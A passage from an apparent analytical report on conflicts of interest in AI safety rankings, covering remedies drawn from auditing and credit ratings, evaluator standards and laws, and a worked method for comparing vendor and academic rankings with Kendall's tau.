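| Recuse the person who has the tie | That person's direct influence on a decision | The person's expertise, which a small team may need |
| Separate the testers from the sales staff | Pressure from salespeople, and pay that depends on sales | Extra staff, and less shared knowledge |
| Stop selling to the developers in the table | The hope of winning or keeping their business | The revenue, and perhaps the early access that came with it |
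| Have somebody else pay or choose the tester | The tester's dependence on a developer's goodwill | A levy or fund, and somebody to run it |

### What each remedy leaves in place

Disclosure leaves the incentive in place and relies on readers to correct for it, which they may do badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the other person guessed too high suggested about $20, and about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

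Guessing at coins is very different from choosing a chatbot for a bank. Disclosure is still worth having because every stronger remedy depends on it. For example, nobody can ask a director to step aside because of another job if that job is secret. Publishers should at least refuse contracts like the one that stopped Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

Recusal works best when a conflict of interest affects only one person. Zico Kolter could stay out of every decision Gray Swan makes about OpenAI's models, but the colleagues making those decisions would still know that their co-founder has ties to OpenAI.

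Separating the testing and sales teams addresses the everyday problem of a salesperson asking a tester to reconsider a customer's score. The testers' pay shouldn't depend on sales, and the sales department shouldn't be able to reassign them. But both teams still have the same owners, who can see that bad scores drive customers away.

A publisher that stops selling to the developers it ranks no longer has to please them as customers. But it may still have an investor who owns part of a ranked developer, and it may still sell security products to companies that use AI, as Cisco does.

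Letting someone other than the developer choose the tester helps even if the developer pays, because testers no longer win business by being lenient. Having someone else pay does little good if the developer can still choose a lenient tester.

### How three older trades applied them

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 makes it unlawful for an accounting firm to sell certain services to a listed company while auditing it. The section names eight kinds:

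- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- valuations
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or personnel functions
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal and other expert services unrelated to the audit

The regulator can add to the list. Other services, including tax advice, remain legal if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

The ban covers only a firm's audit clients, so the firm may still keep the books of other companies. Clients also still pay for their own audits. To limit the influence this gives managers over the auditor, section 301 of the act has a committee of independent directors hire the auditor and set the fee.

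Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Both the US and the EU allow this. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17g-5 requires agencies to disclose and manage the conflict of interest this creates, and it bans several other conflicts outright. An agency may not issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. It may not rate a company that it has advised on corporate structure, assets or activities. Staff who determine ratings may not negotiate fees or take part in sales.

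The EU's Regulation 1060/2009 also bars credit rating agencies from giving such advice to companies they rate, and requires them to name every client that supplies more than 5% of their annual revenue. Amendments from 2013 require issuers of some complex securities to hire at least two agencies. In 2010, Congress told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a public body would assign agencies to certain securities. The commission reported in 2012 but never set the system up.

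ESG ratings score companies and investments on environmental, social and governance matters. They are probably the closest precedent for AI safety rankings, because investors often pay for them and many rated companies never asked to be rated. Under EU Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, an ESG rating provider may not offer consulting, issue credit ratings or carry out audits from the same legal entity. It may carry out some other activities, such as providing financial benchmarks, if it keeps them clearly apart from its ratings and manages the conflicts of interest.

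The ESG ban on consulting is broader than section 201 because it applies to every customer. It is also easier to get around, since a sister company can do the consulting.

### Evidence that payment changes results

Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid, but its ratings rose after the switch and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose mainly for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from giving a higher rating.

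A better test comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system. The researchers chose each of these factories' auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy.

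Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did, so they passed at least 52 of every 59 factories over the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment pool and how much from the repeat measurements. A publisher of AI rankings could adopt repeat measurements without a pool by paying an outside group to rerun a random sample of its tests.

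The evidence for banning side sales is weaker. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) looked at struggling companies and found no significant link between the non-audit fees an auditor earned from a client and its willingness to warn that the client might fail. Auditors risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation if they miss a failing client. Most publishers of AI rankings face less legal risk, so the result may not apply to them.

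### Where the comparison with AI rankings fails

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from selling certain consulting services to a company it audits, but the firm can still sell them to competitors it doesn't audit. A safety ranking covers the competitors too, so a publisher that applied the same rule to every company it ranks would have to stop selling to nearly the whole industry or leave its customers out, which would make the ranking much less useful.

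Limits on revenue have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. A publisher that earned all its money from those nine would get 11.1% or more of it from at least one of them, so it would need other customers or donors to meet the American 10% rule.

The older rules also apply only when someone has ordered the rating or the rater needs a licence. Anyone can query a chatbot and publish a table without either. Governments could license publishers, as the EU does with ESG raters, but that requirement might stop university groups and critics from publishing, and they may have the fewest ties to the companies being rated.

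Finally, investors can check credit ratings against later defaults. If a tenth of an agency's top-rated bonds default, everybody can see that the agency was wrong. Nobody keeps a comparable count of the harm each AI model does, so a biased safety ranking could survive for years. But outsiders can rerun an AI test within days if the publisher has released the material, while investors may wait ten years to learn whether a bond rating was sound.

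### What evaluators ask of themselves

In December 2025 several organisations that test AI models formed the AI Evaluator Forum and planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at the launch event. The founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio, Transluce and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Under the standard, AEF-1, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts such as financial dependence on a developer, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The forum recommends the standard as a basis for contracts between developers and evaluators. A publisher that tests models as an ordinary customer has no such contract but could still adopt the disclosure rules.

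SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, has published similar rules. It asks companies to cover its costs for some work and takes no money for other work. In each public report, it states which arrangement applied, what access it had and whether that access was too limited to support a conclusion. It refuses funding that depends on results and gives developers no control over its research.

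*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author works at AVERI, proposes stronger rules. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they examine, and anyone else involved would disclose theirs. People who moved between auditing and industry would wait before working on audits of their former employer. Audit firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and avoid depending on any one client. Brundage and colleagues mention that other industries limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but doubt that auditors of so few companies could meet such limits.

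These rules cover audits that use a developer's confidential information. Brundage and colleagues explicitly exclude evaluations that rely only on public access, as most safety rankings do.

### What the laws require

The new laws mostly concern tests that a developer or another client commissions.

| Text | What it does | Does it cover a public ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Companies that sign it must have outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with exceptions | No |
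| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Organisations can earn a state designation as independent verifiers | No, although a designated organisation could also publish one |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Probably not, unless a client commissioned it |

The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". A company can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company selects the evaluators, and the appendix does not call for them to compare its model with a competitor's.

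The Illinois law, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), requires each large developer to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including publishing a safety framework. A clean audit therefore doesn't mean the developer's chatbot is safer than another company's. Because the developer hires the auditor, the law also repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, unless officials add something like random checks.

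California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate evaluators but don't require developers to use them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that SB 813 asks verifiers to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require any developer to get an evaluation. The 2025 version of AB 1405 defined an AI auditor as somebody who assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party, so a publisher that ranked models on its own initiative wouldn't have to register.

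Kalkar and colleagues also explain why a verifier's findings would be hard to turn into a ranking. They want each finding to apply only to one version of a system, in a stated use and setting, and never to a whole developer or model family. A hospital could learn whether a particular triage tool met its requirements, but not whether Claude is safer than Gemini. They are right that the setting matters, but a buyer choosing among twenty models still needs a way to make a shortlist.

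### A score for disclosure

One proposal could apply to rankings without any contract or licence. In July 2026, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, set out a code for judging how well safety research documents its claims. It has eight principles, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Part of the second principle covers funding, conflicts and unequal access:

| Score | What the work discloses |
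|---|---|
| 0 | No funding or conflicts, and no unequal access |
| 1 | Basic funding or conflicts, but not the privileged access that would stop others from repeating the work |
| 2 | All funding and relevant conflicts, and any access that an independent researcher wouldn't have |

Unequal access belongs here because it can matter as much as money. If a developer gives one publisher free queries or a version of the model without filters, no outsider can repeat the test on the same terms. A ranking would earn a 1 at best if its publisher disclosed only that it paid for the work itself.

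Navaie tried the code on eight influential papers about AI alignment and safety. The second principle, which covers disclosure, the reporting of failed experiments and the correction of errors, averaged 0.00 in all four research areas. Navaie doesn't give separate scores for these parts, but the same papers averaged 1.00 in every area on the eighth principle, where a 1 requires basic disclosure. The zeros therefore probably come mostly from the parts of the second principle other than disclosure, or from how Navaie combined the parts.

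The trial was small. One person did most of the scoring, and a second scored three of the papers. The two gave the same score in 83% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Navaie describes the trial as evidence that people can use the scoring system, not as a survey of the field.

The score measures how openly a publisher discloses its conflicts of interest, not how large they are. A publisher that got 80% of its income from OpenAI and said so clearly could score 2, the same as a university with no ties. A buyer should look at the score first and then read what the publisher disclosed.

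Navaie also suggests two measures beyond disclosure. A lottery would select a fixed share of important safety claims for outside checking, so that nobody could steer the checkers towards their own best work. Funders would set aside 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets to pay for attempts to refute prominent results. Both would suit rankings, since checking a sample of responses costs much less than building a new test.

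### When rivals test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another arrangement in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. They relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run, and published the results on 27 August.

OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their system prompts well when a user's message conflicted with those prompts, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that in many of its tests o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse.

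Both companies published results that favoured their competitor, which is some evidence that they tested honestly. But they had agreed to the exchange in advance, and each knew the other was about to publish results about its own products, so they may have gone easy on each other.

OpenAI wrote that it wasn't aiming for exact like-for-like comparisons, because each company had better access to its own models and knew them much better. It also wanted to see what the models might try in unusually difficult situations, rather than estimate how often they would cause harm in ordinary use. Those are good reasons not to rank the models by the results. A developer has probably also trained its models against its own tests, or similar ones.

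In principle, an exchange can measure that home advantage. Let d be the true safety gap in OpenAI's favour and h the advantage that each company's models get on its own tests. OpenAI's tests would show a gap of d + h and Anthropic's a gap of d − h. If OpenAI's models came out 8 points safer on OpenAI's tests and 2 points less safe on Anthropic's, then

d = (8 + (−2)) / 2 = 3 and h = (8 − (−2)) / 2 = 5.

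The calculation requires both companies to measure the same behaviour on the same scale, and to have the same home advantage. The 2025 tests mostly measured different things, so nobody can do it with those results. In a future exchange, the companies could agree on the behaviour and the scoring rule and still write their own prompts.

Cross-tests also depend on goodwill. In early August 2025, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Smaller developers and university groups have no models of their own to offer in return, so an industry that relied on exchanges would leave them out.

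### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the testing?

The main objection to strict separation is that few people can test frontier models well, and many of them have ties to a developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier safety evaluation. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in a frontier developer, often because they used to work there.

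If rules excluded every outside evaluator with a conflict of interest, developers would do more of the testing themselves. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report, warns that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. Allowing some evaluators with conflicts could therefore be better than having no outside evaluation.

Restricted access makes the shortage worse. Developers decide who can use their models and in what form, and researchers who probe models without permission may face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Even well-connected testers get limited time. One METR employee spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but couldn't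 query the model involved.

The objection is strong for audits like these but much weaker for public rankings. An auditor needs to see logs, interview staff and test unreleased models. A ranking compares products that customers can already buy, so a competent university group with a budget for queries can produce one, as Stanford did with HELM Safety. Rankings that test models for dangerous weapons capabilities are an exception, because those tests need scarce specialists and sometimes special permission.

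Rules can also limit what a conflicted expert does without excluding the expert. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone without ties to the developer leads the audit. They acknowledge that the leader could be a front for the subcontractor, and suggest requiring the leader to sign the findings. For a ranking, someone who owns OpenAI shares could write attack prompts, as long as other people choose the models, set the thresholds, settle disputed verdicts and decide the publication date.

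Anthropic has partnered with Accenture, a consulting firm, to set up an evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Accenture's large staff helps with the shortage, but the firm also earns money by helping companies adopt Claude. American auditing rules restrict close business relationships between an auditor and its client to prevent this kind of conflict of interest.

Evaluators accept ties to developers partly because developers grant access as a favour. Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to agree on access before work begins. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive details from a report but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluator would say whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Evaluators with these rights would have less need to please the developer to be invited back. A publisher that gets early access for a ranking could ask for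 the same terms.

Evaluators could also be paid from a shared fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. Evaluators would then not have to rely on one developer for payment, and steady funding might allow more teams to form.

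Developers would still share an interest in mild tests, and the forum answers to them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to its members' internal ones, to use "where appropriate". The fund would be more convincing if the companies had to contribute and an outside board chose the recipients, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy, but recommend none yet because the evidence is thin. They want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Regulators could begin with a trial like the one in Gujarat. They would randomly assign some models to evaluators paid from a pooled fund and others to evaluators chosen by the developer. A third group would then repeat a sample of both sets of tests.

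## Compare a vendor's ranking with academic benchmarks

Pooled funds and randomly assigned testers are years away at best. A buyer who has to choose a model sooner can check how closely the vendor's ranking matches an academic ranking of the same models. University researchers have conflicts of interest too, but few of them sell filters or red teaming, so a result that vendors and academics both reach is harder to attribute to a sales motive.

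The comparison has five steps:

1. Match the harm. A ranking of resistance to jailbreaks and a ranking of social bias can both be right and have nothing in common.
2. Match the model versions and the test conditions, including filters, system prompts and attacks.
3. Keep only the models that appear in both rankings.
4. Compute a rank correlation, a single number for how similar the two orders are.
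5. Look for the causes of any disagreements, and consider bias last.

### Kendall's tau, worked by hand

Kendall's tau, which Zhang used to compare judge instructions, is the easiest rank correlation to compute on paper. Take every possible pair of models and check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders and there are n models, then

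τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Here are a vendor's and a university's rankings of five invented models:

| Model | Vendor's rank | University's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 2 |
| Birch | 2 | 1 |
| Cedar | 3 | 5 |
| Elm | 4 | 3 |
| Fir | 5 | 4 |

Five models make ten pairs. Both publishers rank Alder and Birch above Cedar, Elm and Fir, and Elm above Fir, so seven pairs match. They disagree on the order of the other three pairs (Alder and Birch, Cedar and Elm, Cedar and Fir), so tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4.

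A pair that is tied in either ranking counts towards neither C nor D. Most statistical software offers a version called tau-b, which is useful when there are many ties because it makes the denominator smaller to allow for them.

### Why a few shared models prove little

Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly. The last column below gives the lowest tau that unrelated rankings reach less than 5% of the time.

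| Shared models | Chance of perfect agreement | Tau needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | Even 1.00 isn't enough |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,628,800 | 0.47 |

The tau of 0.4 in the example is weak evidence that the vendor and the university measured anything in common. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 29 give a tau of 0.4 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this closely about 24% of the time. A low tau from a handful of models is equally weak evidence that the rankings really disagree.

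### HELM Safety, the usual academic reference

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched HELM Safety in November 2024, partly because developers' own reporting was patchy. HELM Safety reported results for 24 models on five benchmarks, 120 in all. Kaiyom and colleagues counted only 17 of these for which full results for the current model were already public, and 13 of the models had no public results at all.

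The scores below are for the six leading models of late 2025 listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The prompt counts come from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* and its companion pages, *BBQ*, *XSTest*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *SimpleSafetyTests*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Prompts | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests, such as help with cybercrime | 400 | 0.40 to 0.98 |
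| SimpleSafetyTests | Refusal of blunt requests about severe harms | 100 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| BBQ | Social bias, in multiple-choice questions | 999 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Refusal of attacks that people wrote in earlier conversations | 995 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal, with some unsafe lookalikes | 450 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

BBQ has fixed correct answers, but language models judge the responses to the other four benchmarks. At launch, the judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and both companies also had models in the ranking. Stanford NLP keeps the runs in a public folder, so readers can check the verdicts.

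HELM Safety weights the five benchmarks equally, but only HarmBench still separates these models much, so a model's rank in this table depends mostly on its HarmBench score. GPT-5 averaged 0.98 and Grok 4 averaged 0.84, and HarmBench accounts for about 0.12 of that 0.14 difference.

HELM's version of HarmBench also differs from the original. Kaiyom and colleagues chose the benchmark "to measure the efficacy of jailbreaking techniques", and its creators applied 16 kinds of attack to the requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, HELM sends the requests unaltered and uses its own classifier. A buyer comparing HELM Safety with a vendor's jailbreak ranking would therefore be comparing results from different test conditions.

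### Which academic rankings cover the models of 2026

HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers now maintain the software when they have time, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on the leaderboards. The latest version Stanford AIMS Lab describes has 81 systems and came after the October 2025 version, so it might include a few models from early 2026. It can't include anything released since June, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Luna.

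The main academic ranking of newer models is EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Research* describes the group as a non-profit led by Zhijing Jin, who works at the University of Toronto. The index covers 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, but none of Anthropic's larger Opus or Fable models. Its results come from a single point in time, though the code is public and anyone who can pay for the queries could extend it. Individual papers sometimes test newer models, as EmbodiSafety did with Claude Opus 5.5, but they typically cover a handful and nobody updates them.

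A buyer considering a model released last month will usually find results only from its developer, security vendors and companies like Artificial Analysis. This is probably the best reason to read vendor rankings.

### F5 Labs against the academic rankings

F5, which sells application security, has published a monthly top ten of AI models since 2025. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on CASI, which measures resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, and on ARS, which covers attacks on agents. F5's own testing product produces the scores.

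Very few models appear both in a ranking from a vendor or non-profit and in an academic one:

| Vendor or non-profit ranking | Academic ranking | Shared models |
|---|---|---|
| F5 Labs CASI, November 2025 | HELM Safety, the six models above | 3 |
| F5 Labs CASI, August 2026 | EuroSafeAI, September 2026 | 2 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | EuroSafeAI, September 2026 | 2 |
| F5 Labs CASI, November 2026 | EuroSafeAI, September 2026 | 1 |
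| Cisco's 15 proprietary models | EuroSafeAI, September 2026 | 1 |

Of the models iAfrica named from Gray Swan's tracker, none is in EuroSafeAI's index, although the tracker covers 78 models and probably shares some.

The only comparison with even three models is the oldest:

| Model | F5 Labs CASI | HELM Safety average | HarmBench within HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
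| GPT-5 | 80.31 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.60 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

F5 and Stanford order two of the three pairs of models the same way but disagree on the order of Claude and GPT-5, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. A random ranking of three models would match Stanford's at least this well half the time, so this comparison can't support any conclusion about F5.

A top ten also gives some information about the models missing from it. R1 was tenth in November, so any other model F5 tested must have scored below 72.60. If F5 tested the other three models in the HELM table (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4), the order of 12 of the 15 pairs would be known. Nine of them match HELM Safety and three don't. Depending on the order of the missing models, tau would be between 0.27 and 0.53, below the 0.73 needed for six models. But F5 may not have tested all three. Grok 4 was tenth in October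 with 76.06 and then dropped off the list, which could mean that its score fell or that F5 stopped testing it, and F5's page doesn't mention Maverick.

Anyone repeating the exercise should start from HELM's full list of 81 systems, which probably includes more of F5's ten.

The 2026 overlap is a single pair of models, which is too small even for this comparison because two rankings can agree or disagree on one pair by chance. In August, F5 put Claude Sonnet 5 ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.2 points, while Emmerson and colleagues put Haiku ahead by 2.1 points.

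Tau also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In March F5 gave Haiku 4.5 a score of 96.90 and GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 37.56. EuroSafeAI gave them 89.92 and 82.91. Both publishers rank Haiku higher, so the pair counts as full agreement, but a buyer would rule out GLM-5 based on F5's table and shortlist it based on EuroSafeAI's.

### Harms, conditions and noise

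EuroSafeAI has published two rankings that cover different harms. The first, from early 2026, covered human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful actions. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next ranked above OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Llama 4 Maverick came fifth of 14. In the September index, which covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, OpenAI's models average 67.5 and Alibaba's 48.3, and Maverick comes 15th of 18. The two rankings include different sets of models, but EuroSafeAI published both, so a difference in publisher can't explain the change.

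Two rankings may also put different models first because they cover different harms. Stanford runs a second safety leaderboard, AIR-Bench, whose results appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AIR-Bench by 0.93 to 0.90. The whole lead comes from one category, system and operational risks, where GPT-5 scores 0.98 and Claude scores 0.81. Claude is ahead on content safety and societal risks, and the two tie on legal risks.

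Test conditions can affect a model's safety score as much as the harm being tested. In EuroSafeAI's index, GLM 5 and Qwen 3.7 Flash score almost the same on the reworded requests (80.1 and 80.3). But in the invented scenarios, which add documents and a conversation history, GLM 5 scores 85.8 and Qwen 64.3. A vendor that tested only requests without this added context would rate the two models about equally.

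Different test conditions are also the most likely reason F5 and HELM disagree about Claude and GPT-5. GPT-5 leads by six points on HELM's plain HarmBench requests, which is more than the margin of error of about three points for 400 prompts. F5's test consists of attacks. GPT-5 may refuse plain requests more reliably while Claude resists jailbreaks better.

Noise is easy to underestimate because a score with two decimal places looks precise. F5's monthly tables show how much one publisher's scores for the same model can move:

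| Model | May 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |

F5 wrote in June that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family had "posted the steepest family-wide decline". Qwen3.5 is an open-weight family, and its published weights don't change from month to month. All four models' scores fell in June and recovered by August, so the test probably got harder and then easier, or F5 changed how it judged or hosted the models. F5 has added new attacks to the test before, for example in October 2025.

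F5's May and June top tens share seven models, and tau between the two orders of those models is (15 − 6) / 21 = 0.43. GPT-5.4 Mini moved from last of the seven to third. From July to August, with six shared models, tau was 0.87. It makes sense to calculate this month-to-month figure first, because an academic ranking can hardly be expected to match F5's ranking better than F5's next monthly ranking does.

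Readers should also check for clerical errors. F5's CASI table for February 2026 has the same ten models and scores as the one for April and doesn't match F5's comments about February, so anyone who used it would be comparing the wrong month's scores.

Some publishers warn that their results are noisy. MLCommons lists prompt sampling, judge errors and varying responses as sources of noise. In a disclaimer in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of eight open-weight models, Cisco cautions that repeating the tests may not give identical results. Cisco also says there that the findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions".

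### How closely do honest benchmarks agree?

Academic benchmarks sometimes agree with each other, and when they do, a vendor's disagreement with one of them means more. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench have six models in common in the Future of Life Institute's tables, and they put all 14 untied pairs of those models in the same order. In the September index, EuroSafeAI's four risk categories rank the nine developers very similarly, with tau between 0.75 and 0.94 for every pair of categories.

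These figures overstate how much independent researchers agree. Stanford runs both leaderboards, and HELM Safety took its risk categories from the earlier work behind AIR-Bench. EuroSafeAI used the same judges and rewriting model for all four risks.

In other cases, benchmark rankings are uncorrelated. HarmBench and XSTest are both part of HELM Safety, but for the same six models they rank six pairs in the same order and six in the opposite order, with three ties, which gives a tau of zero. XSTest partly rewards models for answering, and its scores are so close together that small errors can change the order.

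Benchmarks can also agree because they all measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave this problem its name. The paper reduced each model's results on general benchmarks to a single capability score and measured how closely safety scores correlated with it across dozens of models. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. A developer could therefore report a more capable model's better score as progress on safety without having done any work on safety.

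Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) uses this research to argue that many common benchmarks track capability more closely than "safety itself". This claim is too strong, because nobody has a separate measure of safety to compare the benchmarks with. A correlation with capability isn't always a fault, since a more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request.

Recent rankings don't all follow capability. F5 lists an average performance figure beside each CASI score, and the rank correlation (tau) between the two is 0.24 for the August 2026 top ten. Two unrelated orderings would produce a tau at least that high about one time in five. These are only the ten models F5 ranks safest, though, and the full table might show a stronger link. In EuroSafeAI's index, six of the nine developers had a smaller or older model that outscored a larger or newer one. Llama 3.1 8B,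 a small model from 2024, scored 72.4 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 60.7, though Maverick should have scored much higher if the index mainly measured capability.

Readers can run the same check on any safety ranking. If it orders models in nearly the same way as a capability index, it adds little to what a buyer already knows.

### Evidence that would isolate bias

Bias is the difference between two rankings that remains after accounting for the harms tested, the test conditions and noise. Simply comparing two published tables can't account for all of these, but three kinds of evidence would come closer.

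A judge with no ties to the vendor could rescore the vendor's raw outputs. The prompts, models and responses would be identical, so any change in the ranking must come from the scoring. Rescoring wouldn't detect bias in the vendor's choice of prompts. To test for that, an academic group would have to run its own prompts on the same systems with the same attacks.

A list of the vendor's customers would allow a different test, which counts how many places higher each shared model stands in the vendor's ranking than in the academic one. If ten models are shared and the three from customers gained the most places, chance would produce that result one time in 120, because there are 120 ways to pick three models from ten. With four shared models and two from customers, there are only six ways, so even the strongest possible result would occur by chance one time in six. Customers may also differ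 from other developers in ways that affect the scores. If all the customers sell closed models with filters and most other developers don't, the filters could explain the whole difference, so the comparison should cover only closed models.

The strongest evidence would be a change over time, as in the study of Standard & Poor's bond ratings. If a developer's models rose three places in the vendor's ranking soon after the developer became a customer, but didn't rise in an academic ranking, and other developers' models didn't move, it would be hard to find a harmless explanation. F5's monthly scores would suit such a study, but outsiders would also need the dates of its contracts and the scores below tenth place.

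Academic rankings need the same scrutiny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna judged most of the responses in EuroSafeAI's ranking, and their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, ranked first and second. On a sample of 95 responses, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.79 against 0.82. The published agreement figures are broken down by risk, not by developer, so they don't show whether Claude favors Anthropic's models. But both judges scored more than 12,000 of the same responses, and Emmerson and colleagues released their data, so anyone could check whether the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is wider when Claude is the judge.

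### Developers' own scores against outside scores

Outside tests should tend to produce lower scores than developers' own tests, because a developer can choose the benchmark, the settings and which result to publish. The best-known case is OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. Epoch AI later tested the model and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported, though under different conditions.

There is much less evidence about safety scores, partly because there has been so little to compare. When HELM Safety launched, 103 of its 120 results had no full published counterpart for the same model. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 mostly measured different things, so they can't supply the missing comparisons either.

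A buyer can still check individual claims by finding a benchmark that both the developer and an outsider have run on the same version. It has to be a benchmark on which models still differ, because an inflated score would be hard to notice on one like SimpleSafetyTests, where the six models above score between 0.92 and 1.00. If the developer's and outsider's scores differ, both may still be right, because the developer may have tested the product with its filters on while the outsider tested the model without them. It seems reasonable to treat a developer's safety score as the best the model is likely to do, but there is no evidence for lowering it by any particular amount.

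### The Aymara study, a vendor's paper in academic form

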